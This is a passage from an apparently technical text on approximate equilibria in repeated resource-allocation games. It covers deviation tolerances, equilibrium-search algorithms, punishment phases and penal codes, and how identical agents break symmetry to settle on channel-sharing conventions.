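B − V = δ/(2(1 + δ)(2 − δ)),

or 0.215 at δ = 0.9. Since the other two states offer no gain, this is the tolerance of the convention. Value iteration gets there quickly. If it starts from 4.091, the value of following the rule, the next estimates are 4.209, 4.263 and 4.287. Each of them is the value of staying off for one more round before going back to the rule.

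The 0.215 figure applies to an agent that hasn't flipped its coin yet. An agent that has just seen heads gets 3.972 by obeying and 4.306 by staying off until the other gets through. The gain of 0.334 is the tolerance under the stricter definition, which tests every action the rule may prescribe. Burkov and Chaib-draa point out that other players cannot detect a deviation that uses only actions the rule sometimes prescribes. Here, an agent that stays off on purpose looks the same as one with a run of tails.

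The result also depends on the collision cost c. With c = 2 and δ = 0.9, the value of following the rule drops to 3.636, while the value of staying off is still 4.306, so the tolerance rises to 0.670. With c = 1/(1 + δ), about 0.526, accessing and staying off are equally good and the tolerance is 0. For smaller c, accessing becomes the profitable deviation.

With c back at 1, the effect of patience looks like this.

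| δ | Following the rule | Best response | Total gain | Average gain | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.444 | 0.111 | 0.056 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 4.091 | 4.306 | 0.215 | 0.022 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 49.010 | 49.256 | 0.246 | 0.0025 | 0.5% |
| 0.999 | 499.001 | 499.251 | 0.250 | 0.00025 | 0.05% |

The relative gain is exactly (1 − δ)/2. It goes to 0 as δ rises to 1, and so does the average gain, but the total gain rises towards 1/4. Someone who calls the rule "nearly an equilibrium for patient agents" is right in the average and relative units, but the temptation itself gets slightly stronger with patience. A better description is that breaking the rule never gains an agent more than a quarter of a transmission, at any δ. (This is the gain when only one agent deviates; if both stay off, neither ever gets through.)

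### Why one-shot checks are not enough

Under the one-deviation property that Modica gives for exact equilibria, a set of strategies is subgame-perfect if and only if no agent can gain by departing from it in a single round, after any history, and then following it again, so there is no need to check longer, more complicated deviations.

For the proof, suppose that an agent can profit by deviating forever. Payoffs in the very distant future hardly count, so the deviation is still profitable if the agent returns to the convention after some large number of rounds T. In the last round in which it deviates, the agent is making a one-shot deviation, which by assumption gains nothing, so it would do at least as well by returning to the convention one round earlier. Repeating this step T times removes the whole deviation without lowering the agent's payoff, so the deviation can't have been profitable.

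With a tolerance, the steps are no longer free. Suppose that each one-shot deviation gains at most η. Removing the deviation in round t, counting from 0, can then lower the agent's payoff by up to δᵗη. Removing all of them can lower it by up to

η + δη + δ²η + … = η/(1 − δ).

A sustained deviation can therefore gain up to η/(1 − δ), even though no single departure gains more than η. If η = 0, the bound is 0 and the exact principle holds.

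Some conventions reach the bound. Suppose two agents alternate on the channel, which has a small spare slot beside it. In every round, an agent can use the slot to send a short message worth 0.01, whatever it is doing on the channel. The convention leaves the slot idle. Using it once gains 0.01, but at δ = 0.99, using it in every round gains 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, as much as an extra transmission. Checking only one-shot deviations would put the tolerance at 0.01, a hundred times too low. This is why the definition of an approximate equilibrium covers deviations over many rounds.

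The bound is often far too high. For the coin-then-alternate rule at δ = 0.9, it gives 0.118/0.1 = 1.18, more than five times the true gain. By the removal argument, the gain from a sustained deviation is exactly the discounted sum of the one-shot gains the agent collects along the way. An agent that keeps staying off collects 0.118 in each round of flipping, but the flipping continues with probability only 1/2 after each round, so the sum is 0.118/(1 − 0.45) = 0.215. The sustained gain comes close to η/(1 − δ) only if the agent can keep collecting the small one-shot gain for as long as the game lasts.

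If no one-shot deviation gains more than (1 − δ)ε, the convention passes with tolerance ε. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.99, the limit is 0.001 per deviation. Solving the Bellman equation is usually better than relying on this check.

### Searching for approximate equilibria

So far the convention has been given. The algorithm of Burkov and Chaib-draa searches for strategies, working with average payoffs. It builds on a way of splitting up payoffs that Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti introduced in 1990. An equilibrium for two players gives a pair of payoffs v, and the pair is a weighted average of what happens now and what happens later:

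v = (1 − δ) · (this round's payoffs) + δw,

where w is the pair of average payoffs from the next round on. Alternating on the channel at δ = 0.9 gives 0.526 to the agent that goes first and 0.474 to the other, and indeed (0.526, 0.474) = 0.1 × (1, 0) + 0.9 × (0.474, 0.526).

For v to be an equilibrium payoff, w must be one too, because play after the first round also has to be an equilibrium. In addition, no player may prefer to take its best one-round payoff now and then receive its worst equilibrium payoff. These conditions define the set of equilibrium payoffs in terms of itself, so the algorithm starts with a set that is certainly too large and cuts it down.

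With two players, the starting set is a square running from the lowest payoff in the game to the highest on each axis. The algorithm then takes each square it still has and tries to find actions for this round, and a w inside the surviving squares, that produce a point in the square and leave no player with a reason to deviate. If there are none, it deletes the square. After a pass without deletions, it cuts every remaining square into four and starts again. (With n players the squares are n-dimensional cubes, and each splits into 2ⁿ.)

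The surviving squares also supply the strategies, with each square becoming a state of a machine. In each state, the players take the actions the algorithm found for that square, and the machine then moves to the square that contains w. If a player visibly deviates, the machine moves instead to the square with the lowest payoff for that player. The algorithm checks the machine by the value iteration described above, holding the other players' strategies fixed, and stops when no player can gain more than ε by deviating and the machine's payoffs fall no more than ε short of the ones it was built to deliver.

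Burkov and Chaib-draa prove that the gain from deviating is at most 2l/(1 − δ), where l is the side of the squares. As in the one-shot bound, the factor 1/(1 − δ) appears because small errors in each state's payoffs add up over the rounds. The search therefore ends by the time l reaches ε(1 − δ)/2. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.99, l is then 0.00005, so in the worst case the search is very slow when players are patient.

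Randomised strategies need more work because there are infinitely many possible probabilities. The algorithm uses an optimisation program to choose which actions get positive probability and how much. The program attaches a different future payoff to each of these actions, so that the player is indifferent between them to within the size of a square. For two players this is a linear problem with some yes-or-no variables. For three or more, the probabilities of several opponents multiply together, so the problem is non-linear and much harder to solve. One version of the algorithm assumes that the players see a common random signal, and it keeps every equilibrium payoff. The version without a signal can miss some equilibria in which players randomise.

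One of their test games is the battle of the sexes, in which two players want to choose the same thing but disagree about which. Swapping the labels on one player's actions turns it into Kuzmics and colleagues' game with roles worth 2 and 1. For δ near 0, the algorithm approaches the three equilibria of the one-round game, with payoffs (2, 1), (1, 2) and (2/3, 2/3). For δ near 1, the payoff set also contains (3/2, 3/2), an equal split. The run took 15 seconds for ε = 0.5, 165 seconds for ε = 0.1 and 1,750 seconds for ε = 0.025.

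The algorithm gives each player its own part in the machine, which is a drawback for allocation games. It identifies which divisions of the resource are sustainable, but not how identical agents would reach one of them.

### Faster algorithms and harder games

If two players share a public random signal but don't randomise over their actions, their exact set of equilibrium payoffs is a polygon. Abreu and Sannikov (2014), in *An algorithm for two-player repeated games with perfect monitoring*, prove that it has at most three corners for each pair of actions in the one-round game, so at most 12 in the two-agent channel game. Earlier methods could produce more corners with every pass, but this algorithm keeps at most four points per pair of actions. It can do so because at a corner either the players repeat the same actions for ever or at least one of them is just indifferent about deviating.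 The algorithm can handle the alternation in the coin-then-alternate rule but not the coin flips.

*Algorithms for Stochastic Games with Perfect Monitoring* (Abreu, Brooks and Sannikov, 2020) extends the approach to games that change from round to round, and gives an example with more than two players in which the number of corners is infinite. *An algorithm for two-player repeated games with imperfect public monitoring* (Karabegovic, 2024) covers two players who see only a noisy public signal of each other's actions, again without randomised actions.

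In other work, players learn an equilibrium while they play. Learning algorithms usually try to keep regret low, meaning the difference between what a player got and what it would have got from the best alternative in hindsight. The usual measure assumes that the opponents would have acted the same way whatever the player did, which is wrong if they retaliate or take turns. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) defines a measure that includes the opponents' reactions. In the paper's repeated prisoner's dilemma, players who keep the usual regret low end up defecting and get 0.2 per round. Two tit-for-tat players get 0.6 per round and have low regret on the new measure, though not on the old one. If all players keep the new regret low, they can learn certain subgame-perfect equilibria, provided that strategies don't depend too heavily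 on the distant past and the alternatives in the comparison don't change too much over time.

Regret divided by the number of rounds is an average gain per round from deviating. Liu and colleagues call for regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that this average approaches 0. The total gain can still grow without limit, so this guarantee is weaker than the coin-then-alternate rule's fixed quarter of a transmission.

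In general, approximate equilibria can be very hard to find. Halpern and colleagues start from a 2010 result by Christian Borgs and colleagues about repeated games with three or more players. Borgs and colleagues add one player to any one-round game with k ≥ 2 players and turn it into a repeated game. Finding an equilibrium with tolerance ε/(8k) in the repeated game is as hard as finding one with tolerance ε in the original game. The one-round problem is PPAD-hard when ε has to shrink as the game grows. A solution always exists, but no known method finds one in time polynomial in the size of the game.

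Halpern and colleagues accept the proof but not the conclusion that repeated games are intractable. They argue that the players also have limited computing power, so the only deviations that matter are those a player could compute in polynomial time. If the players can also remember past rounds and public-key encryption is secure, a polynomial-time algorithm finds an approximate equilibrium, including a subgame-perfect one. The algorithm first computes a correlated equilibrium of the one-round game and turns it into a fixed cycle of actions, then finds a punishment for each player. Standard linear programs give both the correlated equilibrium and the punishments. The players have to be patient because, after a deviation, the punishers need many rounds to exchange keys, and the proof allows the deviator the highest payoff in the game in each of those rounds. The gain counts as small only because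 it is measured as an average over rounds and δ is very close to 1.

Earlier work on one-round games had shown that approximate equilibria of two-player games are hard to find at some fixed tolerance, but larger tolerances might still have been easy. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with payoffs between 0 and 1 and enough players, no polynomial-time algorithm can find an approximate equilibrium at any fixed tolerance below 1. At a tolerance of 1, any behavior would count as an equilibrium. The proof assumes that a standard problem in the PPAD class takes nearly exponential time. Like the channel game with c = 0, the hard games are symmetric and have only 0 and 1 as payoffs.

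Allocation games avoid the difficulty because some of their equilibria are obvious, such as any fixed assignment of different agents to the channels. It is harder to find a rule that identical agents can all follow, but a designer who proposes one only has to check it. The machine can be small even with many agents. Suppose that 16 agents compete for 4 channels under the bourgeois convention and can see which channels are taken. Each agent's state is then the number of channels taken and whether it holds one of them. This gives nine states, for which a computer can solve the Bellman equation almost instantly.

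## How punishment phases set the tolerance

In many conventions, when the other agents notice that one has broken the rule, they start a punishment phase that leaves the deviator worse off for a number of rounds. The coin-then-alternate rule has no such phase, and its schedule continues whatever the agents do. With punishment, the tolerance depends on how the immediate gain from deviating compares with the expected loss.

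### Gain now, loss later

Suppose that an agent can gain g in the current round by breaking the convention. The others detect this with probability q. If they do, the agent gets ℓ less per round than it otherwise would have, for the next T rounds. An agent that breaks the rule once and then complies again has an expected gain, in total payoff, of

g − qℓ(δ + δ² + … + δᵀ).

If the net gain from a single deviation is zero or less at every opportunity, the agent never gains by deviating. If it is positive at some opportunity, ε must be at least that large, and usually larger, because the agent can deviate again. The loss ℓ is the loss to an agent that responds to punishment as well as it can, so ℓ is smaller if the agent can still transmit occasionally while being punished.

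Magazinnik's *Repeated Games* gives an example from trade policy. Two economies each get 10 per round under free trade. If one imposes protection while the other trades freely, it gets 12, and mutual protection gives them 4 each. The gain from deviating is therefore g = 2, and the loss per round of retaliation is ℓ = 6. If retaliation is certain and lasts one round, protection is unprofitable when 6δ ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 1/3. The threshold falls to about 0.264 with two rounds of retaliation and to 0.25 with a permanent trade war. Longer punishments lower it only a little because the loss from one round is already three times the gain.

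Punishments are less effective when detection is unreliable. The sum δ + … + δᵀ is always less than T, so if qℓT is below g, no amount of patience removes the temptation. The sum is also less than δ/(1 − δ), so even a permanent punishment deters only if

δ ≥ g/(g + qℓ).

Suppose an agent can gain one transmission by cheating but would lose half a transmission in every later round if caught. If the others always notice, it has no incentive to cheat when its discount factor δ is at least 2/3. If they notice one time in ten, δ must be at least about 0.95.

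### Alternation and the bully

Alternating on a channel needs no punishment. The play in every round is a stage equilibrium (a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game), so g is negative and T can be 0. The same is true of any schedule made up of stage equilibria, as long as the agents keep to it after a collision.

Now suppose that they don't. An agent that suffers a collision on its own turn courteously gives up its turns for good, and from then on the intruder uses the channel in every round. Breaking in costs the intruder c at once. The next round was its own anyway, so the benefit starts in the round after that and comes every second round:

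δ² + δ⁴ + … − c = δ²/(1 − δ²) − c.

With δ = 0.9 and c = 1, the intruder's total is 4.74 if it waits for its turns and 8 if it breaks in, while the victim's total falls from 5.26 to −1. The convention's tolerance is the intruder's gain of 3.26, or 41% of the best-response payoff. At δ = 0.99 the gain is 48.25, since a patient intruder puts more weight on the turns it takes over.

The victim doesn't have to give way every time for this to work. If it gives up after each collision only with probability p, and otherwise keeps to the schedule, an intruder that breaks in on every one of the victim's turns gains

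(pδ²/(1 − δ²) − c)/(1 − (1 − p)δ²).

For p = 1/2 and δ = 0.9 this is 1.90. Intruding is not worthwhile when p is below c(1 − δ²)/δ², which is 0.235 at δ = 0.9 but only 0.020 at δ = 0.99. When agents are patient, even a slight readiness to give way can therefore make intruding worthwhile.

Littman and Stone's *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games* (2001) calls this strategy "Bully". For each of its own actions, a bully works out the other player's best response. It then picks the action with the highest payoff given that response and plays it in every round. On a channel, that means always accessing. In the experiments, the opponents were programs using Q-learning, which estimates each action's long-run payoff from experience. One game was chicken, in which two players who both give way get 3 each. If only one holds firm, it gets 3.5 and the other gets 1.5, and if both hold firm they get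 1 each. Over the last 5,000 of 30,000 rounds, the bully averaged about 3.37. It fell short of 3.5 because the learners kept trying out random actions. Two learners of the simplest kind averaged about 2.45 against each other, because one of them, determined by luck, usually ended up giving way.

An earlier channel-allocation algorithm by Cigler and Faltings had the same problem. They concede that a selfish agent could access a channel all the time and force everyone else to yield. Danassis and Faltings cite this problem as their reason for adding monitoring and punishment to courtesy.

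### An agent that takes more than its share

Alternation uses every round, but a convention that leaves a round unused creates a temptation to deviate, even if no agent ever does. Suppose three agents share one channel on a four-round cycle. Each agent has one round per cycle, worth 1, and they keep the fourth free for emergencies. Leaving that round free is not a stage equilibrium, since any agent could get 1 by using it.

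Let δ be 0.99, and suppose the others notice an unauthorised transmission with probability 0.3. When they do, they can tell who sent it, and they exclude the sender from the channel for the next T cycles. For simplicity, all payoffs within a cycle count as simultaneous, so a delay of one cycle multiplies a payoff by δ⁴, or about 0.961. Honest use of the channel is worth 25.38 in total.

| Cycles of exclusion, T | Gain from cheating once | Gain from cheating at every chance | Second gain as a share of best-response payoff |
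|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 25.38 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.71 | 14.02 | 36% |
| 2 | 0.43 | 7.05 | 22% |
| 3 | 0.17 | 2.34 | 8% |
| 4 | −0.09 | none | 0% |

A punishment phase of four cycles deters cheating. With three cycles, an agent that cheats once expects to gain only 0.17, but one that cheats whenever it is allowed on the channel expects to gain 2.34, which is the tolerance.

More patience would not make the three-cycle punishment deter cheating, because 0.3 × 3 is less than 1. A persistent cheater gets 2 per cycle on the channel, then sits out 0.9 cycles on average. When δ is close to 1, its average payoff is therefore about 2/1.9, or 1.05 per cycle, against 1 for an honest agent. As δ approaches 1, the relative gain from cheating falls from 8% to about 5%, but the total gain grows without limit. With a four-cycle punishment, the cheater's average is 2/2.2, or about 0.91.

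The required length of exclusion depends heavily on detection. If the others notice only one transmission in ten, they need 14 cycles of exclusion, and if they notice fewer than about 4%, even permanent exclusion is not enough.

### Why the others would punish

The threat to exclude an offender lowers the tolerance only if the other players would carry it out. If punishing reduces a player's own payoff, what that player could gain by not punishing also counts towards ε. In the empty threat that Modica describes, this gain is 20.

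*A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) gives one solution. The players follow an arrangement that gives each more than a particular stage equilibrium would. After any deviation, they play that stage equilibrium forever. A deviator gains once and then loses in every later round, so the threat works if δ is high enough. The threat is also credible, since repeating a stage equilibrium is always subgame-perfect. On the channel, the three agents could switch to the symmetric mixed equilibrium, in which each accesses at random and has an expected payoff of 0. That would deter the cheater, but the two honest agents would also lose their entire payoffs.

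Friedman's punishment is not always harsh enough to deter deviations. Modica gives an example in which two firms each choose a low, medium or high output. If both choose low, they get 10 each. A firm that switches to medium while the other stays low gets 15. In the only stage equilibrium, both choose medium and get 7 each. Returning to this equilibrium forever deters deviation only if δ is at least 5/8. At δ = 0.6, a firm that deviates still gains 0.5 in total.

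A short, severe punishment does better. After any deviation, both firms choose high for one round, which gives each a payoff of −15, and then return to low. If either firm refuses, they repeat the punishment round. A firm that refuses gets 0 instead of −15, but then gets −15 instead of 10 in the next round. It gains 15 now and loses 25 a round later, so refusing is not profitable if δ ≥ 3/5. At δ = 0.6 the tolerance drops from 0.5 to 0, even though the punishment round is far from a stage equilibrium.

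Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, developed this idea into a general theory of penal codes. A simple penal code has one punishment path for each player, so with the path the players are supposed to follow, there are n + 1 paths for n players. If player i deviates in any way, at any time, everybody moves to the start of player i's punishment path. If i deviates from its own punishment, the path starts again. If another player deviates during it, everybody moves to that player's path. Abreu proves that strategies this simple can sustain any course of play that a pure-strategy subgame-perfect equilibrium can produce. With discounting, each player has a worst equilibrium, which can serve as the punishment for all of that player's deviations.

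So to check a convention, a designer needs to examine only n + 1 paths, not a separate response to every possible history. Abreu's theorem covers games where players move simultaneously within a round, such as the channel game. Mailath, Nocke and White (2004), in *When the Punishment Must Fit the Crime*, give examples where players move in sequence within a round and the punishment sometimes has to depend on what the deviator did as well as on who deviated.

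### Exclusion as a credible punishment

In many games, the harshest punishment hurts the players who impose it. Manea (2016), in *Repeated Games*, notes that the punishers then need an incentive of their own, and that none is possible if a punisher and the deviator have identical payoffs. For example, Littman and Stone's answer to the bully, a strategy called "Godfather", offers a deal that is good for both players and, whenever the other player breaks it, holds that player to the lowest payoff it can enforce. In chicken, Godfather does this by holding firm, and if the other player holds firm too, Godfather gets 1 when it could have had 1.5 by giving way. Cooper, Lee and colleagues, in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, look for the behaviour that punishes enough with the least loss to the punisher, taking the other player's response into account.

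In an allocation game with more agents than resources, the other agents can easily punish an offender by excluding it. At least R agents remain, enough to fill all R resources, so exclusion is itself a stage equilibrium in which the offender is one of the agents that stay off the resources. The offender gets 0, the lowest payoff that any punishment can hold it to.

In the four-round example, the two honest agents can take over the offender's round and the free one, so each gets 2 per cycle instead of 1 while the exclusion lasts. They therefore have no reason to let the offender back early, and they have a reason to accuse another agent falsely. The evidence that triggers an exclusion must be impossible for any agent to fake.

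Exclusion fails if there are as many resources as agents. With 4 agents and 4 channels, the three punishers can fill only three channels, and an offender that knows which one is free gets its full payoff. In Kuzmics and colleagues' game, everyone gets nothing unless every role is filled, so excluding the offender would punish the others too. The others can still give the offender the worst role permanently, which is also a stage equilibrium. In the football example, whoever breaks the rotation has to keep goal.

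Excluding an offender doesn't lower the punishers' payoffs as long as the offender stays off the channel. If it keeps transmitting, it collides with whoever is using the channel, and both lose c. Subgame perfection rules out this behavior because the offender would be hurting itself, but a punisher facing a truly stubborn offender might prefer to give way. With two agents and one channel, the punisher accesses the channel in every round, which is exactly what a bully does. The only difference is which agent both expect to yield, and the convention has to specify that.

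### Punishing a group

Exclusion also requires the others to know who broke the rule. When every agent has its own round, the schedule helps to identify them, but an unlabelled transmission in the free round could have come from any of the three. If the agents are anonymous, they can respond only by punishing everybody, including the victims. Danassis and Faltings allow for both cases by having an outside monitor either cut off the offender or, if agents exceed their quotas, deny access to all.

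Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, analysed the problem for a cartel. Each firm agrees to restrict its output but can see only the market price, not what the others produce, and the price also falls when demand is weak. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. If the market price drops below it, they all return to the ordinary competitive output, which is an equilibrium of the stage game, for a fixed time and then resume the cartel.

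In this equilibrium no firm ever cheats, and every firm knows it, so they all know that a low price means weak demand. They still start a price war whenever the price is low, because if they ignored low prices, over-producing would become profitable and the cartel would fail. The firms would gain by agreeing to skip the price war, but subgame perfection requires only that no firm can gain by deviating alone, and none can because the price war is a stage equilibrium.

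Green and Porter contrast this with industries that award contracts by competitive bidding, where the firms can take turns winning. A bid out of turn is visible to everyone, so no punishment has to happen. They mention a "phases of the moon" system that makers of high-voltage switchgear used to decide whose turn it was.

Group punishment can be added to the four-round example. Suppose that the agents can't identify the sender of a transmission in the free round, and that interference sometimes looks like one. An alarm then goes off with probability 0.05 in a cycle in which nobody cheats and 0.35 in a cycle in which somebody does. After an alarm, all three agents play the mixed equilibrium, worth 0, for T cycles. With β = δ⁴ for the discount per cycle and f for the false-alarm probability, Green and Porter's equation for the value of cooperating becomes

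V = 1/(1 − β + f(β − βᵀ⁺¹)).

An alarm costs an agent (β − βᵀ⁺¹)V, and cheating makes an alarm more likely by 0.3.

| Cycles of punishment, T | Value to each agent if nobody cheats | Gain from cheating at every chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.38 | 25.38 |
| 2 | 23.19 | 7.40 |
| 3 | 22.29 | 3.48 |
| 4 | 21.49 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 20.77 | none |

Four cycles of punishment are no longer enough to deter cheating, because false alarms reduce the future payoffs that an agent stands to lose, so punishment has to last five. The agents then spend a fifth of their time in punishment even though no one has cheated, and each gets 18% less than it would without false alarms. When the agents can identify the sender, a false alarm only transfers the channel from one agent to the others. Here they can't, so the channel goes largely to waste during punishment.

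The table also shows why agents might accept an approximate equilibrium. Agents that would not bother to cheat for a total gain of 0.90 can use the four-cycle punishment and be better off than under the exact equilibrium. Similarly, Porter showed that cartels do best by sacrificing some profit in normal times, which weakens the temptation to cheat and allows rarer or shorter price wars.

Collisions are a poor trigger for group punishment while agents are still working out the order of access. Under the coin-then-alternate rule, both agents access the channel in a quarter of the early rounds, even when both follow it. If any collision triggered punishment, a third of all runs would end in punishment before either agent had accessed the channel alone.

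Cigler and Faltings consider a symmetric strategy in which two agents never settle into taking turns. Each agent accesses the channel with probability 1/(2(1 + c)) in every round, and the agents punish a deviation by playing the mixed equilibrium. With c = 1, each agent accesses a quarter of the time and expects 1/8 per round, much less than the 1/2 it would get from alternating. An agent that accessed in every round would get 1/2 against an honest partner, four times its intended payoff. The partner can't infer much from any one access, because the strategy allows it. It could punish only after, say, five accesses in a row, but an honest agent accesses five times in a row by chance in about one in a thousand sets of five rounds, so honest agents would still sometimes be punished.

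False alarms can make permanent punishment greatly reduce the value of cooperating. In the four-round example, with false alarms in 5% of honest cycles, punishing for ever after the first alarm would lower that value to 11.4, less than half its value without alarms. Magazinnik makes the same point about players who make mistakes. A temporary punishment requires more patience from them than a permanent one but may still be preferable, because cooperation can recover. People do not necessarily choose temporary punishments, though. *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion* reports an experiment, designed to test Green and Porter's theory among others, in which permanent price wars described the players' behaviour better than the temporary ones their theory assumes.

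## How identical agents reach a convention

When two agents flip fair coins and then alternate, the tolerance of 0.215 (at δ = 0.9 and c = 1) comes entirely from the coin flips, since neither agent can gain by deviating once the alternation has begun. If they randomise with the right probability instead, identical agents can settle their roles in an exact subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is the natural benchmark for an approximate one. They still lose some payoff while doing so, and the size of the loss depends mainly on the convention they are trying to reach.

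### Breaking symmetry

Two identical agents that follow the same rule choose each action with the same probability as long as they have acted alike. If the rule never randomises, they make the same choice in every round, so on a single channel neither ever transmits successfully. A workable rule therefore has to randomise until the agents happen to act differently. Their histories then differ, because one accessed the channel and the other did not, so the same rule can assign them different actions.

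According to Kuzmics and colleagues, *Learning How to Cooperate* (Haller and Crawford, 1990) was the first proper study of this idea in repeated games. The players have identical preferences and only need to find a compatible pair of actions, as with the telephone call that gets cut off. They randomise until they succeed once, then treat that success as a precedent. They can repeat the same actions or swap them in a regular pattern, and they never fail again. Haller and Crawford show that the best strategies of this kind are consistent with subgame-perfect equilibrium.

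Bhaskar objects that the players still have to choose between repeating their actions and swapping them. Suppose they play twice, each success pays 1 to both, and they choose at random in the first round. If both repeat after a success, or both swap, each expects 1.25 over the two rounds. If one repeats and the other swaps, they clash after every success, and each expects 0.75. Nothing in the game favours either convention, so choosing one is the same kind of coordination problem they started with. If each picks a convention at random, they expect 1 on average, the same as if they ignored the first round. Goyal and Janssen, who ask how far perfectly rational agents can learn to coordinate, make a similar point.

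A conflict of interest removes the difficulty because it makes one convention better than the other. Suppose the roles are worth 2 and 1 and the game is played twice without discounting. If the players keep their roles after a success, the better role is worth 4 in total and the other 2. Each player then asks for the better role with probability 5/7, they succeed in the first round 41% of the time, and each expects a total payoff of 1.62. If they swap roles after a success, both roles are worth 3 in total. Each player then asks for each role with probability 1/2, they succeed in the first round half the time, and each expects 1.83. Both players prefer swapping before they know who will get which role, so rational players have a reason to settle on it.

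In general, the most efficient symmetric equilibria of the infinitely repeated game are egalitarian (Bhaskar, 2000, *Egalitarianism and efficiency in repeated symmetric games*), meaning that the players expect the same payoff from the moment they first act differently, whichever action they took. If the players are impatient, with δ at 1/2 or less, only one convention comes closest to this. The player who gets the better role first has it once and then gives it up for good. If δ is above 1/2, infinitely many schedules share the payoffs exactly equally, so the players again have to choose between conventions.

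### How hard agents fight

The channel game adds a cost for collisions. Let W be the total discounted payoff, from the round in which exactly one agent accesses the channel, of the agent that accessed it (the winner). Let L be the other agent's total (the loser's). Suppose that each agent accesses with probability q until that happens, and let V be what each expects at the start. In equilibrium, an agent must be indifferent between its two actions, so V must equal both

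(1 − q)W + q(−c + δV), the value of accessing, and

qL + (1 − q)δV, the value of staying off.

The second equation can be rearranged to give

V = qL / (1 − δ(1 − q)),

which is less than L whenever L is positive and q is below 1. Before the roles are settled, neither agent can expect as much as the loser will get. The rest of the winner's payoff goes on collisions and delay.

Under the bourgeois convention with δ = 0.9 and c = 1, the winner keeps the channel forever, so W is 10 and L is 0. V is therefore 0, and the first equation becomes 10(1 − q) − q = 0, so each agent accesses with probability 10/11. They collide five times on average before one wins the channel. At the start, each agent's expected discounted gain from owning the channel is 3.32, equal to its expected discounted loss from collisions.

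The fight lasts longer when agents are more patient, because the prize is larger and they will risk more collisions to win it. They collide W/(2c) times on average, which is 50 at δ = 0.99, and each agent's expected payoff is still 0.

Under turn-taking, the winner gets 5.263 and the loser 4.737. The agents are indifferent when each accesses with probability about 0.43, which gives each an expected payoff of about 4.19. If they alternated from the first round, they would average 5 each, so each loses about 0.81 in reaching the convention. This loss rises only to about 0.90 as δ approaches 1, because the winner's advantage is never much more than half a transmission.

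Agents that instead flip a fair coin expect 4.09 each, about 0.10 less than in the exact equilibrium. However, they don't need to calculate the exact probability, which depends on δ and c.

Symmetric agents could do better than the exact equilibrium. If both accessed with probability 0.353 before alternating, each would expect a payoff of 4.225. But an agent that instead accessed in every round until it got through would expect 4.47, which is 0.25 more. Agents access too often in equilibrium because each wants to go first and ignores how much its collisions reduce the other's payoff.

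Bhaskar finds the same excess in two-round versions of chicken. There the egalitarian convention can make it less likely that exactly one player gives way, but it still raises both players' expected payoffs because it makes them less aggressive, and they do fairly well when both give way.

### Many agents and many channels

Cigler and Faltings extend the equilibrium to N agents, R resources and a public signal with K values. The agents settle who uses what separately for each value of the signal. An agent that gets a resource alone keeps it for that value until the agents have filled every resource for every value. The convention starts in the next round. Their theorem covers "uniform" conventions, in which agents that have won resources for the same number of signal values have the same expected payoff from then on. For every uniform convention that is itself an equilibrium, there is a symmetric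 subgame-perfect equilibrium that reaches it.

The proof relies on continuity. When there is only one signal value, an agent that has not yet won a resource compares accessing with staying off, and the value of each changes continuously as the other agents' access probability rises from 0 to 1. If staying off is at least as good when nobody else accesses, 0 is an equilibrium probability. If accessing is at least as good when everybody else accesses, 1 is an equilibrium probability. Otherwise accessing starts out better and ends up worse, so the two values are equal at some probability in between, which is an equilibrium. With several signal values, the probabilities affect one another and must be solved for together, and a standard fixed-point theorem shows that a solution exists.

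The losers' payoff matters as much here as it does with two agents. In one comparison, four agents compete for one channel with c = 2 and δ = 0.8. If the winner gets 4 and the other three get nothing, each agent accesses with probability 0.31 and has an expected payoff of 0. If the winner gets 2 and the others get 1 each, each agent accesses with probability 0.15 and has an expected payoff of 0.70.

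For the bourgeois convention there is an explicit formula. When m resources are still free and n agents have none, each of those agents accesses with probability

m · (1 − (c/(c + 1/(1 − δ)))^(1/(n−1))),

or 1 if the formula comes out above 1, and picks one of the free resources at random. This is the one-round formula with the payoff of a single success replaced by 1/(1 − δ), the value of keeping a resource forever. With 16 agents, 4 channels, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, each agent accesses with probability 0.59 at first. Once only one channel is free, the 13 remaining agents each access with probability 0.18.

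If the formula gives a probability below 1, an agent is indifferent between accessing a channel and staying off, both now and at every later stage. Never accessing is therefore one of its best responses, and since that is worth 0, its expected payoff is 0. The payoff is positive only if there are enough channels for every agent to try at once. For 16 agents with c = 1, this takes 7 channels at δ = 0.9 but only 4 at δ = 0.99, because winning a channel is then worth ten times as much. In the second case each agent still expects only about 1.6, whereas an equal share of the 4 channels would be worth 25.

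Cigler and Faltings measure such losses with the price of anonymity. This is the highest total payoff of all agents in any subgame-perfect equilibrium, including those that give identical agents different roles from the start, divided by their total payoff in the symmetric equilibrium. A price of 1 would mean that the agents lose nothing by being interchangeable. The price is 10/8.37, or about 1.19, for two agents that take turns with δ = 0.9 and c = 1. It is infinite for the bourgeois convention with scarce resources, because the agents' expected total payoff is 0. The market convention, which charges agents for access, keeps the price finite when there are more than two agents.

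Cigler and Faltings prove that, under the bourgeois convention and for a fixed discount factor δ, the expected number of rounds until every resource has an owner grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of resources. More patient agents take much longer to settle. Two agents competing for one channel need about 6 rounds at δ = 0.9 and 51 at δ = 0.99.

The exact equilibrium becomes harder to calculate as the number of signal values, K, grows. For each value, the agents may either randomise or all access for certain, and it isn't known beforehand which they will do. The algorithm of Cigler and Faltings tries the possible combinations one by one, and for each it solves up to 2K equations in which unknown probabilities multiply unknown payoffs. There are 2ᴷ combinations, so 10 signal values give 1,024 and 30 give more than a billion. They therefore look for an approximate equilibrium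 that is easier to compute, and find that a fixed access probability is enough if the agents are patient.

The agents would also have to know N, δ and c to do this calculation, and if the equations had several solutions, they would all have to choose the same one. Cigler and Faltings leave open which convention has the lowest price of anonymity. They note that finding an optimal convention is NP-hard in general (no known method solves every case in a reasonable time), although it may be easier for allocation games of this kind.

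### Why patient agents cannot share unequally and efficiently

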